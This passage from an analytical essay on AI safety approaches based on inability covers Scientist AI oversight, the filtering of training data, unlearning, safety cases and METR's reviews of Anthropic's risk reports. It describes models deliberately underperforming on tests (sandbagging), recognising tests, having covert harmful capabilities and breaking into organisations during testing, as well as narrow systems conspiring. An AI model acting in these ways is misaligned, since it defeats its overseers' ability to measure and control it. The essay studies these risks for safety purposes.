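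Bengio and his co-authors suggest using these probabilities to supervise AI agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm and block the action if that chance exceeded a limit. The limit would have to be very low for an agent that takes many actions. If the limit were 0.1 percent per action and the risks were independent, an agent that took 1,000 actions just under the limit would have about a 63 percent chance of causing harm at least once (1 − 0.999^1000).

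This design would preserve far more knowledge than Drexler's narrow services or a model with filtered training data. It would work only if training a system to predict the world very well doesn't also make it pursue goals, and nobody has tested this at the highest levels of ability. The 2025 paper describes how the system might work but doesn't report building one.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

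The best experiments on withholding an ability concern factual knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a language model would stay ignorant of dangerous biology if it never read about the subject. They worked with a harmless stand-in, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats. Their method had four steps:

1. A program searched every training document for terms from a list of relevant keywords. It flagged about 8 percent of the documents in the main training set.
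2. In the stricter version of the filter, the researchers removed everything the program flagged.
3. In the milder version, a small AI model reread the documents flagged for the last stage of training and restored those it judged harmless. This roughly halved the share removed at that stage, from 9.4 to 5.0 percent.
4. The researchers trained new models from scratch on the filtered text, and a comparison model on all of it. Every model had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and trained on the same amount of text.

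The comparison model answered about half of the test questions correctly, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. The filtered models did much worse on this material, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated abilities. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

The ignorance also lasted through further training. People who download a model can train it further, which often undoes safety measures that developers added at the end of the original training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as models with the best such measures. This resistance matters most for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't take them back.

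However, a model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information if someone gives it the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining filtering with other defenses, though no combination they tried resisted every attack. Their models were also small, and a larger one might work out some of the missing facts from the rest of its training data.

Later work suggests that filtering can still work in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford used ordinary medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered out individual words and passages instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the models' knowledge of neighboring subjects. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. For the largest ones they tested, it was equivalent to a 7,000-fold cut in the computing power used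 for learning medicine. These models were still far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Igor Shilov and colleagues trained a model on text about an unwanted subject but directed what it learned about that subject into a separate part of the network, which they then deleted. This can work even if some relevant documents are mislabeled. A developer could also keep the complete model for approved laboratories.

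Removing knowledge from a model after training is harder. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Samyak Jain and colleagues, which found that extra training usually adds a thin "wrapper" around an ability and leaves the ability in place. That explains why suppressed knowledge can return quickly. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues report that even the best unlearning methods designed to resist tampering withstand only several hundred steps of further training. They also accept that unlearning prevents some good uses, since a vaccine researcher may need the same facts as an attacker.

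These results support the claim that developers can change one ability without changing the rest, at least for knowledge found in identifiable documents. Developers have less evidence that they can withhold planning, the ability whose absence would do most to prevent a takeover in the earlier comparison. Novels, business reports and computer code all contain traces of planning, so there is no obvious set of documents to remove. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers don't yet know which kinds of ability this method can control.

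### Safety cases that rest on inability

A developer who relies on a gap has to convince other people that it exists. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a safety case as a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft and nuclear plants. For an AI model, the simplest kind claims that the model can't do the harm at all. It usually works like this:

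1. The developer writes a threat model for the harm.
2. Testers choose tasks that need the abilities it lists but are no harder than the real thing.
3. They give the model good tools, enough computing power and any extra training that might help, so that it performs as well as it can.
4. If it still fails, they conclude that it couldn't cause the harm.

Arguing that a model is safe because it lacks an ability has an advantage over arguing that it is safe because it behaves well. A model that can't do something won't do it, whatever its goals are and whoever is using it. But the lack of an ability is harder to prove than its presence, because a single success on a test proves that the model has the ability, while a failure may mean only that the testers didn't draw it out.

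Suppose experts think there is a 50 percent chance that a model can carry out an attack. If a test would reveal the ability 95 percent of the time, and the model fails it, that chance drops to about 5 percent. If the test would reveal the ability only half the time, the chance is still 33 percent after the model fails. The safety case therefore depends on how thoroughly the testers tried to bring out the ability.

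Even a thorough test may include too few attempts to rule out rare successes. If a model fails 30 times in a row, its true success rate could still be almost 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 failures in a row. An attacker who can keep trying might need only one success.

Lee and colleagues add that developers discover a model's abilities after training it, instead of designing each one in advance. New software or further training can reveal abilities that the original tests missed. A model may also recognize a test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. For models that anyone can download, testers should check what happens when someone retrains the model to cause harm, but Bengio and colleagues say such checks are uncommon.

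A deliberate gap in a model's abilities supports a stronger safety case than an accidental one. If a model fails a biology test after its developer removed the relevant text from its training data, the training records help explain the failure, so sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) is a less likely explanation. Without that removal, the developer would have only the test result as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

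In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, used 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit to the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (METR, 2026). The model did too well for the tasks to reveal one. METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made poor choices on an open-ended research task. METR based this judgment on several kinds of evidence, since the 38 tasks alone couldn't establish it.

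### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic uses such an argument in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). One part of the report considers whether its models might cause a catastrophe because they have goals that nobody intended, which researchers call misalignment. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. The argument also relies on claims about the models' goals and Anthropic's safeguards.

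Anthropic also says the argument could fail if its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, if they recognize tests more often than it thinks, or if their abilities change suddenly as they grow. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August because its models had broken into real organizations during tests.

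In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). Their best guess was that the risk from the July models was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them suspect that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

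METR's doubt about Anthropic's methods matters more for the future than its agreement with the conclusion. If the methods would produce a rating of "low" whether the risk was low or high, the rating provides little information. In METR's view, the July models were safe largely because they lacked certain abilities, which nobody had withheld on purpose. A new model might have those abilities, so the safety argument has to be made again for each one. Anthropic was already using an unreleased system, Model 2, which it considered a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks.

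For the brief October review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared in November and considered whether AI was dangerously speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic believed they had not.

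METR had questioned Anthropic's evidence before. METR (May 2026) had concluded that an earlier report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was "very low". METR (March 2026) had also warned that Claude Opus 4.6 might have recognized some tests of its alignment, which would weaken the results.

The problem goes beyond one company. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Inability is an attractive basis for a safety case because tests of ability are easier to design than tests of hidden goals, but that basis disappears as models improve.

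### Whether anyone would buy them

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that general systems that act on their own are more useful than limited ones, so a company that limits its products may lose customers. He added that an AI that can act learns better because it can choose which experiments to run and which information to look for.

Drexler replies that customers want tasks done and gain nothing from a system with long-term goals of its own, so a collection of services could satisfy them as well as one general agent. The Singapore Consensus similarly argues that many people ask chatbots only for simple facts, summaries or ideas, which don't require the most intelligent model.

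Recent experience supports Branwen's view of autonomy. Bengio and colleagues describe OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, and its derivatives as the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. They admit that methods for avoiding dangerous abilities are "not always reliable or competitive" in practice. Buyers may also have little reason to prefer a narrow system. When Prunty and colleagues matched six AI systems to 18 kinds of work, the same general model ranked first for all 18.

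Aguirre proposes using the law to change the incentives. If a company had to pay for any harm caused by a system with all three of the properties he names, a safer product could become more profitable. This could work within a country that enforced the law, but companies elsewhere could still build and sell the riskier system, so the policy would need international agreement.

The commercial objection is much weaker against filtering. Few customers need detailed knowledge of biological weapons, and O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering took almost no extra computing power and caused almost no loss of general ability. Companies also already accept some losses for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, listing strong biological safeguards among the measures that were very costly to the company. Those safeguards don't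 necessarily remove abilities, but a company willing to pay for them might also accept the losses from leaving some knowledge out.

### Whether narrow systems would stay narrow

People can combine limited systems into a more general one, as in a patchwork AGI. Drexler's proposal depends on such a combination, since his services are meant to cover every task together. He argues that the combination needn't behave like one agent, because its parts have different jobs and no shared long-term goal. He also thinks developers can prevent the parts from conspiring by giving them different designs, training and information, and by limiting how they communicate.

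Real AI systems may not differ enough for this to work. Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so they might also overlook the same danger or accept the same bad argument. Limiting communication is more promising because it doesn't depend on how similar the models are, but services that can't share information will do some jobs worse.

Scientist AI could become an agent in a similar way. A user could ask it which action would most likely achieve a goal, take that action, describe the result and ask again. The system would still have no goals of its own, but the user and the system together would behave like an agent with the user's goals. The design could therefore reduce the risk that an AI turns against people while doing much less to stop a person from using it against others. Its operator could have it refuse questions whose answers were likely to cause harm,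 but anyone with a copy could remove that restriction.

Filtering training data resists recombination better in one respect, because two models that both lack a fact can't supply it to each other. But a search engine or another company's model trained on unfiltered text may be able to supply it. Bengio and colleagues therefore want developers to share their filters, and expect them to agree, since none benefits from having this material in its training data.

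### Whether ignorance would damage judgment

In another form of the Golem Problem, developers may withhold an ability that the system needs to behave safely. For example, a laboratory might use an AI assistant to check orders for genetic material. If the assistant lacks knowledge of dangerous viruses, it can't help anyone make one, but it may also approve an order that an expert would have stopped.

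Drexler argues that an AI system can be safe without being ignorant. A translation service needs to know a great deal about the world to avoid mistakes, but having that knowledge doesn't give it goals of its own. He thinks developers should limit a system's goals and powers but let it have any knowledge that helps it do its job well. Scientist AI applies this principle more strictly, combining as much understanding as possible with no freedom to act.

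That answer works for accidents and loss of control but not for misuse, because a person with bad intentions can exploit a knowledgeable system even if it has no goals. Supporters of filtering can reply that a filtered model can still use information that someone provides. This limits the protection filtering offers, but it also means the laboratory could give its own assistant a confidential list of dangerous sequences without adding it to the public version. Rathi and Radford also found that they could train filtered models to recognize medical questions and decline them, so a model may be able to identify a risky subject even if it has learned little about it.

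Separate systems could also do the two jobs. A public assistant might lack the dangerous knowledge, while a guarded system that has it checks orders. The guarded system could only approve orders or refer them to a person. Thieves would have a strong reason to steal it, so its owner would have to protect it as carefully as the laboratory protects its viruses.
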